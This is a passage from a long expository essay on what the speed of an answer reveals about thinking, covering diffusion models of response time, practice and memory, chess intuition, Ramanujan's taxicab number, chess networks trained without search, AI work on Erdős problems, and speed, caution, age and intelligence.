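| Original | 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 s | 0.67 s | 96% |
| Slower uptake | 1.18 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 s | 0.80 s | 87% |
| More caution | 2 | 2.07 | 1.035 | 0.30 s | 0.80 s | 98% |
| Longer output delay | 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.43 s | 0.80 s | 96% |
| Slower uptake with a head start | 1.18 | 1.6 | 1.07 | 0.30 s | 0.67 s | 94% |

An observer who knew only the mean times could not tell the three slower thinkers apart. Counting errors would soon identify the one with slower uptake, who gets 13 answers in 100 wrong. The cautious thinker makes about two errors in 100 and the one with an output delay makes about four, so the observer would need roughly 400 answers from each to clearly distinguish that difference from chance.

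The spread of response times also helps show why answers are slower. A longer output delay adds the same 0.13 seconds to every answer. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* states this assumption explicitly, saying that non-decision time shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. A lower drift rate hardly changes the fastest answers but makes the slowest ones much slower. Greater caution also delays the slowest answers most, but it noticeably delays the fastest ones too. Ratcliff and colleagues therefore urge researchers to check the whole distribution. In one experiment on recognising letters, a version of the model matched the median time well but missed the fastest and slowest answers by several hundred milliseconds.

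The last row of the table shows mimicry, where two different processes predict the same observable behaviour. This thinker takes in evidence at the slower rate of 1.18 but starts at 1.07, two thirds of the way to the right answer. The formulas give P = 0.920/0.977, or 94%, and a mean decision time of (1.6 × 0.942 − 1.07)/1.18 = 0.37 seconds. This thinker has the same mean time as the original one but makes two more errors in every hundred answers.

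Slow errors can be a sign that a thinker had a head start, but they don't prove it. The thinker with a head start takes 0.65 seconds on average over correct answers and 0.91 over wrong ones, because the point has to travel further to reach the wrong end. In this simple version of the model, the original thinker takes 0.67 seconds over both. But errors can also be slow if the drift rate varies from one question to the next, because the difficult questions produce answers that are both slower and more often wrong. Ratcliff and colleagues say that people make slow errors when choices are hard and they are being careful, and fast errors when choices are easy and they are hurrying. A fuller version of the model therefore lets the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary.

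Asking questions with the opposite answer is a better test. The thinker may lean towards "left", which helps when the dots move left and hurts when they move right. When the dots move right, the same formulas, with z now 0.53 from the wrong end, give 73% correct and a mean of 0.84 seconds. The original thinker does equally well in both directions. An observer who asked only questions whose answer was "left" would miss this difference.

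An initial lean may also affect Donders's comparison. Ratcliff and colleagues model the go/no-go task with two boundaries, one for pressing the button and a hidden one for holding back, and a starting point closer to pressing. If they are right, people may respond faster in the go/no-go task partly because they already lean towards pressing, and subtracting go/no-go times from choice times doesn't measure an inserted stage.

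### Seventeen teams and a blind test

Researchers have to work in the opposite direction from the worked example, inferring causes from response times and errors. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) tested how well they do this. Twenty psychology students at the University of Basel each made 2,808 judgements about moving dots, after 400 for practice. The experimenters varied difficulty by moving either 10% or 20% of the dots in the same direction. They varied caution by telling the students to be fast or accurate. To create a bias, they made one direction twice as common as the other in some blocks and told the students so.

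| Instruction | Easy: mean time and accuracy | Hard: mean time and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Be fast | 0.49 s, 85% | 0.52 s, 75% |
| Be accurate | 0.63 s, 95% | 0.75 s, 86% |

Students who hurried through easy judgements were right about as often as students who took care over hard ones, but answered a quarter of a second sooner. The two conditions would have looked nearly the same from accuracy alone.

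The experimenters then put together 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions. Together they covered every combination of changes in ease, caution and bias, including no change. Seventeen teams of specialists received the data without knowing what had changed. For each data set, they had to say which condition, if either, had the higher ease, caution, bias and non-decision time. The experimenters had never tried to change non-decision time but didn't tell the teams this.

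No two teams used the same procedure. On average, 71% of their 56 inferences were correct, and individual teams ranged from 62% to 84%. That is well above guessing, but a team that answered "no difference" every time would still have scored 52%, because 29 of the 56 comparisons involved no intended change.

More complicated methods didn't do better. The simple diffusion model averaged 74% and the fuller version 73%. The best team used EZ2, a shortcut that estimates the simple model from averages and variances. Two teams fitted no model and relied on rules of thumb, such as inferring a difference in ease when accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. They averaged 74%, though Dutilh and colleagues point out that the teams' rules came from years of working with the models. Teams using the linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which separate counters race towards a threshold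 without moment-to-moment noise, averaged 66%.

When the students had been more cautious, most teams using the diffusion model correctly noticed the caution but also wrongly inferred a longer non-decision time. Teams using the ballistic model tended to infer, also wrongly, that the task had become easier. Most teams of every kind missed the supposed bias in three data sets, probably because students who were trying to be accurate had shown no measurable lean towards the more common direction.

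If the inferences about non-decision time are left out, the ten diffusion-model teams average about 83% correct, compared with 36% for always answering "no difference". Dutilh and colleagues advise caution about this kind of rescoring because they thought of it after seeing the results.

Some of the inferences counted as mistakes may also have been correct. The experimenters knew what they had told the students to do, but not everything the students did in response. People who want to be accurate may try harder, which would raise the drift rate, or may check that they are about to press the right button, which would lengthen non-decision time. Whether they do either is unsettled, and how well each method scores depends partly on the answer. When Dutilh and colleagues rescored the inferences on the assumption that caution also makes people take in the evidence better, every class of method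 scored between 76% and 84% on the data sets where this assumption gives a clear answer. When they assumed instead that caution also lengthens non-decision time, the simple diffusion model scored 83% and the ballistic model only 56%.

Bompas, Sumner and Hedge (2024) give other reasons to be wary of estimates of non-decision time. In *Non-Decision Time*, they found that published estimates range from zero, which is biologically impossible if they represent sensory and motor delays, to more than a second, which is far too long. They measured those delays directly in 11 data sets from people and monkeys, by finding the part of each response time during which a competing image could no longer influence the response. Brightness, colour and size affected the measured delays, as expected, while attention and deliberate slowing did not. The models' estimates did not consistently match these measurements.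 A model's estimate of the output delay may therefore increase when part of the extra time was spent deciding. The problem would be greater in conversation, where the delay can also include finding words.

### Whether the model could fit anything

A more radical criticism is that the diffusion model fits data well only because it could fit any data. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that both the diffusion and ballistic models can fit any data if drift rates can vary from trial to trial in any way. Researchers normally assume that the variation follows a bell curve. Jones and Dzhafarov argued that the models' predictions come from assumptions like this, which researchers had treated as technical details, and not from the idea of accumulating evidence.

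The case without noise shows how such a fit is possible. If the point starts 0.8 from each end and moves steadily, a decision time of 0.4 seconds requires a drift rate of 2, 0.2 seconds requires 4, and 1.6 seconds requires 0.5. A wrong answer after 0.4 seconds requires −2. Whatever times and errors an experiment produces, someone can calculate drift rates that would have produced them exactly. The fit explains nothing, since these rates are just the data in another form.

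According to a summary by Ratcliff and colleagues, Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon replied that the proof applies to models with little or no noise during a decision, whereas noise is the diffusion model's main ingredient. Noise blurs the effect of the drift rates, so modest changes to the shape of their distribution make little difference to the predictions. The noiseless model also needs some very odd assumptions. Its drift rates must fall into two separate clusters, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and researchers must invent new clusters for every condition. As a question gets easier, the rare wrong answers must come from an even stronger pull in the wrong direction. Recordings of brain activity on single trials suggest a single cluster.

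A second reply, *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), accepts the proof but calls the result "not surprising", since an infinitely flexible model can fit anything, which is why nobody had proposed one. Jones and Dzhafarov answered both commentaries in *Analyzability, Ad Hoc Restrictions, and Excessive Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models* (2014), whose title repeats the charge of excessive flexibility.

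The replies successfully defend the model that researchers actually use. It makes predictions that could fail, for example that response times will bunch at the fast end and trail off towards the slow end. But there is still a problem with the common assumption that each experimental change affects only one part of the model. Jones and Dzhafarov showed that most assumptions of this kind don't limit what a model with unrestricted variation can fit. The exception is the assumption that telling people to hurry doesn't change their drift rate, which the two considered doubtful. The blind test also gives some reason to doubt it, and Ratcliff and colleagues accept that very strong pressure to be fast can lower the drift rate.

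Ordinary models can also mimic each other. Ratcliff and colleagues describe a simulation in which the drift rate built up over the first 50 milliseconds instead of starting at full strength. The standard model, which has no such build-up, fitted the simulated answers almost perfectly by using different values for its other quantities. Enough data can sometimes distinguish similar models. Researchers analysed ten studies with hundreds of participants to see whether people lower their standard of evidence as time passes. For the great majority, a model with a fixed standard fitted better.

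### One answer to one question

Ratcliff and colleagues apply the standard model to quick choices between two answers, usually made within a second or two. They contrast these with decisions that involve prolonged deliberation, such as which candidate to vote for or which car to buy. A person who works through the fly puzzle has more than two possible answers and may try one method, abandon it and start another, so a single drift rate may not describe the whole process.

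Even where the model does apply, one answer says little. Compare the original thinker with the one whose uptake is slower, and suppose the observer somehow knows that they have the same caution, neutral starting points and non-decision time. In the model, a correct answer after a decision time of t seconds favours the faster thinker by a factor of

e^((v₁ − v₂)a/2 − (v₁² − v₂²)t/2)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two drift rates. With rates of 2 and 1.18, this is e^(0.656 − 1.304t). A correct answer with a response time of 0.80 seconds means t = 0.5 and a factor of 1.00, so it gives the observer no reason to favour either thinker. A response time of 0.50 seconds favours the faster thinker by only 1.5 to 1. No correct answer, however quick, can favour the faster thinker by as much as 2 to 1. An error is more informative: a wrong answer at 0.80 seconds favours the slower thinker by nearly 4 to 1.

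If the person has the higher drift rate, 20 answers will typically favour that conclusion by about 12 to 1, and 40 answers by about 140 to 1. An observer in conversation usually has only one answer, and doesn't know how cautious the speaker is, which answer they already leaned towards or how long they needed to find the words.

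## Fast because of earlier thought

The diffusion model describes only what happens after a person hears a question, but the person may have done much of the thinking behind the answer earlier. This earlier thinking takes at least four forms, and an observer should draw a different conclusion from each.

A person may answer quickly because they remember the answer. A doctor who worked out last year which of two drugs is safer for patients with weak kidneys can name it at once today. Her answer is as good as last year's reasoning if nothing relevant has changed, but her speed shows only that she remembers it.

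A person may instead remember a method. Someone who knows the shortcut in the fly puzzle still has to apply it, so they can also solve the puzzle with different numbers. A quick right answer suggests that they recognised the type of problem and applied the method correctly, but not that they could have invented the method.

A trained person can quickly answer questions that are new to them. *Expertise and Intuition* gives the example of a radiologist who diagnoses a disease almost instantly. The scan is new to her, but years of practice have taught her what to look for. How much to trust her diagnosis depends on whether she has practised on enough similar scans and found out when she was wrong.

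People also repeat conclusions they took from someone else. The answer is then as good as its source, and the speaker deserves at most credit for choosing the source well.

### Half a second to think

Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, argues that someone who answers a complex question quickly has either thought about it before or come up with the answer in about half a second. For example, he might immediately tell someone who wants to get better at maths contests to do lots of problems slightly above their level. Half a second is enough to add two and five, but Chen doubts that it is enough for much insight into anything complicated. If he sounds clever in conversation, he says, it is because people are asking questions for which he already has good answers.

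Chen allows, in brackets, that a reply could combine stored answers with first impressions. Trained skill is a more serious problem for his view. A coach who has read thousands of pupils' solutions may hear about a new pupil's trouble and see at once what is wrong. She hasn't worked out this answer before, but it is more than a first impression. Chen could say that her years of coaching count as computing the answer in advance, but then a quick, good reply would no longer show that she had already considered the question.

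A new answer can also combine old thoughts. In *Cached Thoughts in Conversation*, Ben Casnocha guesses that 90% of what he says in conversation is something he has already said, written or thought about. He was responding to Kaj Sotala, who wanted to build up a stock of ready-made thoughts and learn to steer conversations towards them. Casnocha replies that conversation can bring together two or three old thoughts that he has never considered at the same time. He has had little time to check such a combination when he says it.

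Some people hide their preparation. One of Casnocha's readers thought of Mr Collins in *Pride and Prejudice*, who composes compliments in advance and tries to give them "as unstudied an air as possible".

### Cached thoughts

Computers often store the result of a calculation in a cache so they can look it up instead of calculating it again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues in *Cached Thoughts* that the brain must do something similar. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only 100 steps in a row in half a second, though billions of neurons can work in parallel. He guesses that most human thinking is looking things up. The slowness of neurons is a good reason to doubt that anyone does long calculations in an instant, but it is no more evidence for stored answers than for trained skills, which could also rely on many neurons working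 at once.

Yudkowsky worries mainly about stored thoughts that nobody has examined. He retells a story, whose source he could not find, about a man whose know-it-all neighbour once explained how to remove a chimney: knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop down a level, knock those out, and repeat. Years later the man remembered this advice and followed it to remove his own chimney, with bad results. He realised afterwards that the neighbour knew little about chimneys. Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have been more critical if he had thought of the method himself. People tend to assume that whoever passed on an idea has already checked it.

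A commenter objected that nobody has time to rethink everything, and proposed sharing the work. If 100 people each re-examine ten different beliefs, they cover 1,000, and if one in 100 is wrong, each person has only ten corrections to learn. This would work only if people were willing to publish their corrections and believe each other's. But the objection is sound, and adopting someone else's conclusion can be reasonable. Someone who repeats a pharmacist's advice about a drug has probably done better than someone who tried to reason it out alone.

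### How practice turns into memory

Children first add by counting, and later remember that four and three make seven. In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that people become fast at many tasks in this way. Each time they solve a problem, they store a separate memory of it, which he calls an instance. When the problem comes up again, they answer by calculating or remembering, whichever finishes first.

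More instances give more chances that one of them will come back quickly. Suppose, to simplify, that each memory takes either one second or two to retrieve, with equal probability. Somebody with one memory needs 1.5 seconds on average, somebody with two needs 1.25, and somebody with four needs 1.06. The gains get smaller, and the times also vary less. Logan's more realistic version predicts that response time (RT) falls with the number of practice trials, N, according to a power function:

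RT = a + bN^(−c)

Here a is the time that practice cannot remove, b is the time that practice can save, and c is the rate of learning.

Logan tested this with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C comes two letters after A. Beginners count through the alphabet, and typically take about a second plus 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for each letter counted. Participants practised 80 equations made from ten letters, seeing each equation 72 times over 12 sessions. Logan's fitted curve for true equations that added 2 starts at 2.4 seconds, falls to 1.4 by the tenth presentation and reaches 0.9 by the last. By the end of training, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2. In a thirteenth session, participants switched to letters from the other half of the alphabet, and the extra time per letter rose back to about 0.4 seconds. They seemed to have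 learned particular answers without getting much better at counting.

Rickard found that people had shifted completely to memory by about the sixtieth exposure to each problem. But the power function fitted calculation and retrieval only when he analysed them separately, which he takes as evidence against instance theory. *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks* disputes the shift itself, concluding that people keep counting and only get faster at it. When the problems with the largest number to add were left out, response times still rose with each extra letter after practice.

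Reports from Logan's participants may explain why the largest number matters. Several told him that they had deliberately memorised the problems that added 5 because those were the hardest, and their times on these problems dropped abruptly after about 24 presentations. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson. People may therefore have remembered the hard answers while still counting out the easy ones. The slow thirteenth session doesn't rule this out, since someone who has practised counting from A to J may be no faster at counting from K to T. Both sides agree that practice produced the speed, but they disagree about how much calculation a fast answer still involves.

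### Strong moves in a few seconds

Chess players rely on both memory and trained skill. Professionals memorise their openings, but most games soon reach positions that neither player has seen before.

Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, showed 63 players 56 such positions for five seconds each and asked who stood better, and by how much. The players ranged from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. The positions came from recent games between professionals just below the very top, so that participants would not have read published assessments of them. Stronger players came closer to a chess program's assessment, and skill accounted for 44% of the variance in their errors. Players usually answered two to three seconds after the position disappeared, and the groups did not differ significantly in this time, so an observer could not have identified the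 world-class players by timing their answers.

Strong players also keep much of their strength when they have to hurry. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* compared players' ratings with their results in blitz chess, where each game lasts five minutes. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9, so the best players at normal speed are mostly also the best at blitz. The correlation doesn't show how much worse they all play in blitz. It also doesn't show that they stop looking ahead, because someone who is good at working through future moves may also do it faster.

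*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* studied one player, the world champion Garry Kasparov, and found that he played only slightly below his usual level when he faced several grandmasters at once and had little time for each move. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later counted blunders in games between top grandmasters, defining a blunder as a move about a pawn and a half worse than a program's best choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 with less than thirty seconds. Chabris and Hearst called this difference substantial and concluded that searching through future moves matters more than earlier researchers had claimed.

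Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same figures. With less than a sixth of the time, the players made only 36% more blunders, or fewer than two extra per 1,000 moves. He argues that they should have done much worse if they depended mainly on search. He admits that nobody had worked out how many blunders either theory predicts, and that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games at this level. The figures show that grandmasters can play well after a few seconds' thought, but not how much of chess skill is recognition. But in an experiment that Chassy and colleagues describe, players at every level tended to improve on their first choice of move in complex positions when they had five minutes to think.

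In ordinary tournament games, too, players make some fast moves without having memorised them. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed more than 80,000 moves by professionals, leaving out each player's first fifteen moves, which typically come from preparation. Faster moves were still better on average, even after adjustment for time pressure and the computer-estimated difficulty of each position. One explanation is that a player with a strong and correct intuition has no reason to keep thinking. This doesn't mean that a player who is still unsure would do better by hurrying.

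### Ramanujan and the taxi

The mathematician G. H. Hardy once visited his collaborator Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was ill at Putney in London. As Plus Magazine quotes him, Hardy mentioned that he had come in taxi number 1729, which seemed to him a dull number. Ramanujan replied at once that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways:

1729 = 12³ + 1³ = 10³ + 9³

This story is better documented than the one about von Neumann and the fly, because Hardy was there. But Gyarmati (2026), in *Ramanujan, the taxicab problem for polynomials, and the abc-conjecture*, repeats another version, told by the mathematician Pál Turán, in which the two men shared the taxi and Hardy left a briefcase full of manuscripts in it. Ramanujan reassured him that he remembered the taxi's number because it was so interesting. In that version, Ramanujan could have been thinking about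 the number for the whole ride.

He had probably known about 1729 for years. *The 1729 K3 Surface* (2015) reports that he had written down its special property before he came to England in 1914. In 1913 he asked readers of an Indian mathematical journal to prove a formula that reduces to 12³ = (−1)³ + 10³ + 9³. Moving the (−1)³ to the other side gives the two sums for 1729, 12³ + 1³ and 10³ + 9³. One of the notebooks he filled in India also contains a method for finding pairs of cubes with the same total.

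A page of Ramanujan's so-called lost notebook is also weak evidence of what he knew before the visit, because he probably wrote it afterwards. The page gives a way to generate endless near misses of the form x³ + y³ = z³ ± 1, including 9³ + 10³ = 12³ + 1. Schneider (2012), in *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook*, dates the notebook's contents to the last year of Ramanujan's life, and he returned to India in 1919 and died in 1920.

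Ramanujan also said that 1729 was the smallest such number, which the equation alone doesn't show. He needed to know that no two of the 60 smaller sums of two positive cubes are equal. That would be a lot to check at a bedside, so he may have checked it earlier or read it somewhere. The French mathematician Bernard Frénicle de Bessy had studied the problem in 1657.

The equation takes less effort to find than people often suppose. Wilson (2005), in *An Interesting Number*, writes that he saw 12³ + 1³ as soon as he read the story, because he already knew that 12³ is 1728. Subtracting 10³ from 1729 leaves 729, which is 9³. Still, given the evidence from India, Ramanujan most likely remembered the equation. His reply is therefore weak evidence of how fast he could calculate, but it reflects good reasoning that he had done himself years before.

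### Computation before the question

For an AI model, prior thought is largely training. A computer runs through a huge number of examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples well. The finished model can answer a new question with far less computation than its training took.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how far training could replace calculation in chess. Strong chess programs search through many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The researchers had one of these programs, Stockfish 16, spend 0.05 seconds evaluating each legal move in about 530 million positions from human games. This would have taken a single computer 8,864 days. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The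 network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without searching through the possible replies.

The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, and nearly every game soon reaches a new position, so it could not have done this by remembering answers and had something closer to a trained skill.

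The researchers also held a tournament between programs. The ratings below use a different scale from the one for games against people. A program rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against it.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | – |
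| Ruoss and colleagues' network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | – | 2711 |

Searching added 478 points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. But Leela without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network made up for nearly all of what search added. Ruoss and colleagues warn that such comparisons are rough, because the programs differ in their design and training. Among their own networks, the largest was rated 274 points above the smallest, without any search. It was still rated 412 points below Stockfish, whose evaluations it had learned to predict.

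Doing the work in advance saves computation only if the network chooses enough moves. Stockfish could have used those 8,864 days to choose moves in the same 530 million positions directly. Counting only Stockfish's time, the network would have to choose a similar number of moves before it saved any.

Other researchers soon trained networks to play as well as possible rather than to imitate a program that searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that recognises a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break down, and finds the only move that saves the game. Researchers have also examined whether earlier networks of this kind look ahead internally. A network without an explicit search procedure may still do something like searching while computing its answer.

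### Solutions that already existed

Language models learn from a vast amount of published text, and many can also search the internet while they answer. When a model produces a correct proof, it may have worked the proof out or found it in somebody else's paper.

In October 2025, people at OpenAI confused finding existing solutions with producing new ones. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke of OpenAI announced that the company's model GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder points out that this made it sound as if the model had proved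 them itself. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. His site could list a problem as open just because he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair to the model, since by Bloom's account it had found references. It was Weil who described them as new solutions. The search was also useful, because it found results that the keeper of the list had missed.

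Since then, people have checked such claims more carefully, though not always before announcing them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) follows Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who were using GPT-5.2 to work on problems from the list. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and said that, as far as they knew, no human had solved it before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. In early January the pair solved Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto also had a program called Aristotle check the logic, which established that the proof was correct but not that it was original.

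Earlier solutions were common. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using the company's Gemini model to go through 700 Erdős problems listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature. By May, another DeepMind team had an AI agent that solved nine of 353 open problems on its own, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since built a benchmark from the list to make claims about Erdős problems more rigorous.

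A literature search can find a precedent but can't prove that none exists. Sometimes the strongest evidence of originality is the answer itself. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The model had learned those ideas from earlier mathematicians' work, but it had no published counterexample to copy.

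## Slow because careful, and whether fast means careless

Two people who are both new to a question may still answer it at different speeds, because one wants to be surer before answering. Such differences in caution make it hard to compare people by how fast they respond. They also complicate the popular belief that a quick answer comes from intuition and a slow one from reflection.

### The speed–accuracy trade-off

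People make more mistakes when they hurry. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates the first demonstration for choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer. He sorted their answers by speed and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. Other animals show the same tradeoff. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026), 32 rats watched lights flash on their left and right. The side with more flashes held a reward, and the rats could choose whenever they liked. Over more than 514,000 trials, most of the rats chose more accurately when they waited longer.

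The usual explanation grew out of statistical work by Abraham Wald, Alan Turing and others. An inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods can test one item after another, but each test takes time. In Wald's procedure, the inspector keeps testing until the evidence for one verdict is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how many wrong verdicts the inspector can tolerate. The boundaries in the diffusion model set the required strength of evidence in the same way.

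Hurried people may also guess more. In the 1960s and 1970s some psychologists proposed that people under pressure mix blind guesses with careful answers, so their average accuracy falls even though the careful answers are as good as ever. Heitz describes a test in which Swensson asked people which of two rectangles was longer, then excluded the answers that looked like guesses. The idea fitted the results well when the judgement was easy, but when it was hard, the faster of the remaining answers were still less accurate. Hurried people evidently guess sometimes and at other times answer from less evidence.

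Caution can hide ability, as an invented example shows. Ben takes in evidence faster than Anna, with a drift rate of 2 to her 1.5, and both have a non-decision time of 0.30 seconds.

| Thinker | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Mean response time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, hurrying | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.51 s | 82% |
| Anna, very careful | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.98 s | 96% |
| Ben, hurrying | 2 | 1.0 | 0.49 s | 88% |
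| Ben, careful | 2 | 1.6 | 0.67 s | 96% |

Anna would seem to think faster than Ben if we timed her while she hurried and him while he took care, and she would seem his equal if she was at her most careful and we counted only errors. Ben's advantage is clear only when both set their boundaries the same distance apart, because he is then both faster and more accurate. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (2020) concludes more generally that neither speed nor accuracy can be read directly as a measure of ability.

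The trade-off between speed and accuracy holds for one thinker facing equally hard questions. When questions vary in difficulty, the pattern often reverses, because people answer easy questions both quickly and correctly. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* (2021), older adults answering multiple-choice questions took an average of 9.4 seconds when they were right and 10.7 seconds when they were wrong. Errors were slightly faster than correct answers only on the hardest questions.

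### Slower responses with age

Many studies have found that people respond more slowly from their twenties onwards, and psychologists have often concluded that their thinking slows down too. Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, tested this conclusion on 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80 who had taken an online test designed to measure racial bias. The test asks people to sort words and pictures into categories such as "good" and "bad" by pressing one of two keys, 120 times. The researchers ignored bias and treated each response as a simple two-way choice.

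They fitted the diffusion model to each person's times and errors. *Mental speed across the life-span*, their account for general readers, says standard methods would have taken well over a year, so they trained neural networks on simulated data to estimate the model's parameters.

Average response times were shortest at about age 19. In the harder half of the test, they then rose by 0.006 seconds per year until about age 62. The drift rate increased until about age 30, stayed roughly level until about 60 and then declined. Caution was lowest at about age 18 and non-decision time at about 15, and both increased after that.

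Average response time rises by about 0.24 seconds between ages 20 and 60. The model's formulas give a rough estimate of how much each change contributes. The boundaries move apart by about 0.44, which adds about 0.16 seconds to a decision if the drift rate stays at the sample's average of 1.58. Longer non-decision time adds the other 0.08 seconds. After 60, falling drift rates add to the delay, and responses slow by 0.022 seconds a year.

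Earlier researchers had mostly compared students with people over 60, and often found similar drift rates. That comparison leaves out everyone in between, so it cannot show whether drift rates rise in early adulthood and decline later.

The researchers compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they grew older. The 60-year-olds grew up before home computers, which could have affected how they press keys at any age. The drift rate in this task also depends on how strongly people associate the categories. It averaged 2.10 when "good" shared a key with white people and 1.58 when it shared a key with black people, although the pattern with age was similar in both cases. The researchers also had to leave out nearly 79,000 people who made no errors, because their model used errors to estimate part of the response time. These may have been some of the most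 careful participants, so if many of them were older, the true increase in caution with age would be steeper.

I would also trust the level drift rate more than the exact division between caution and non-decision time. In the blind test by Dutilh and colleagues, specialists who used the diffusion model often inferred a longer non-decision time when only the instructions about caution had changed. Still, a 50-year-old's slower responses on simple choices are poor evidence of slower thinking. We can't tell from one sorting task whether the same is true of long chains of reasoning.

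### Speed and intelligence

People often use "quick" to mean "clever", and some intelligence tests award extra points for fast answers. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023) describes the underlying intuition that if two people are equally accurate, the faster one must be more intelligent.

There is good evidence that people with higher intelligence scores tend to react faster on very simple tasks. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, cite an analysis of 172 studies with 53,542 participants that found this link. They also mention a reason to doubt that speed causes intelligence, since training people to be faster at one task doesn't make them faster at others.

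Schirner and colleagues analysed 1,176 young adults who had taken a test of 24 visual puzzles, each with a hidden rule, in order of increasing difficulty. People with higher general intelligence took longer over the puzzles they got right, with a correlation of 0.5. The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so only people who do well reach the hardest puzzles, which could have explained the longer times. The researchers therefore looked at each puzzle separately, and found that higher scorers were faster on the first eight and slower on the other sixteen.

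Lucky guesses might explain part of this. A person who can't solve a hard puzzle may guess quickly, and some of these guesses will be right. The right guesses would lower weaker solvers' average time for correct answers, even if everyone who solved the puzzle without guessing took equally long.

Guessing of that kind can't explain the results of *Faster ≠ Smarter* (2023), which found that more able children took longer over their wrong answers to moderately hard and hard problems. They may have kept trying longer before settling on an answer. On correct answers, ability and time were unrelated, which differs from the adults' results on the visual puzzles. The two groups differed in age and took different tests, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

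Difficulty also mattered in other studies. In *An IRT–Multiple Indicators Multiple Causes (MIMIC) Approach* (2018), people who were slow on easy test questions had lower ability, but on hard questions those who spent longer were more often right. In *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (2014), researchers matched number puzzles to each person's ability, and the groups with higher and lower IQs took about the same time.

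### Giving up on hard problems

*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) offers an explanation for this pattern. Most applications of the diffusion model treat a person's caution as fixed. Gonçalves instead assumes that people can tell roughly how hard a problem is and weigh the benefit of more thought against the time it takes. On a very hard problem, more thought brings so little progress that it isn't worth the time.

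Suppose a person has no initial lean, a right answer is worth R more than a wrong one, and each second of thought costs c. The person stops once one answer is e^L times as likely to be right as the other. In this simple case, the best choice of L satisfies

L + sinh(L) = v²R/c

where v is the drift rate, the noise is 1, and sinh(L) is (e^L − e^(−L))/2. The mean decision time is

L · tanh(L/2) / (2v²)

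On an easier problem v is higher, so L is higher too, and the person waits for more certainty and is right more often. Decisions take longest when v is neither very low nor very high. When v is close to zero, so is L, and the person more or less guesses at once. When v is large, the evidence comes in so fast that even a high L takes little time to reach.

In the model, more able people find mental effort less burdensome, so they exert more of it, which raises their drift rate. Somebody twice as able has a drift rate about 1.4 times as high, for the same total burden per second. The table gives decision times when the burden of a second of thought equals a tenth of the value of a right answer.

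| Problem | Drift rates | Less able person | Abler person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 2 and 2.83 | 0.52 s, 99% correct | 0.31 s, 99% correct |
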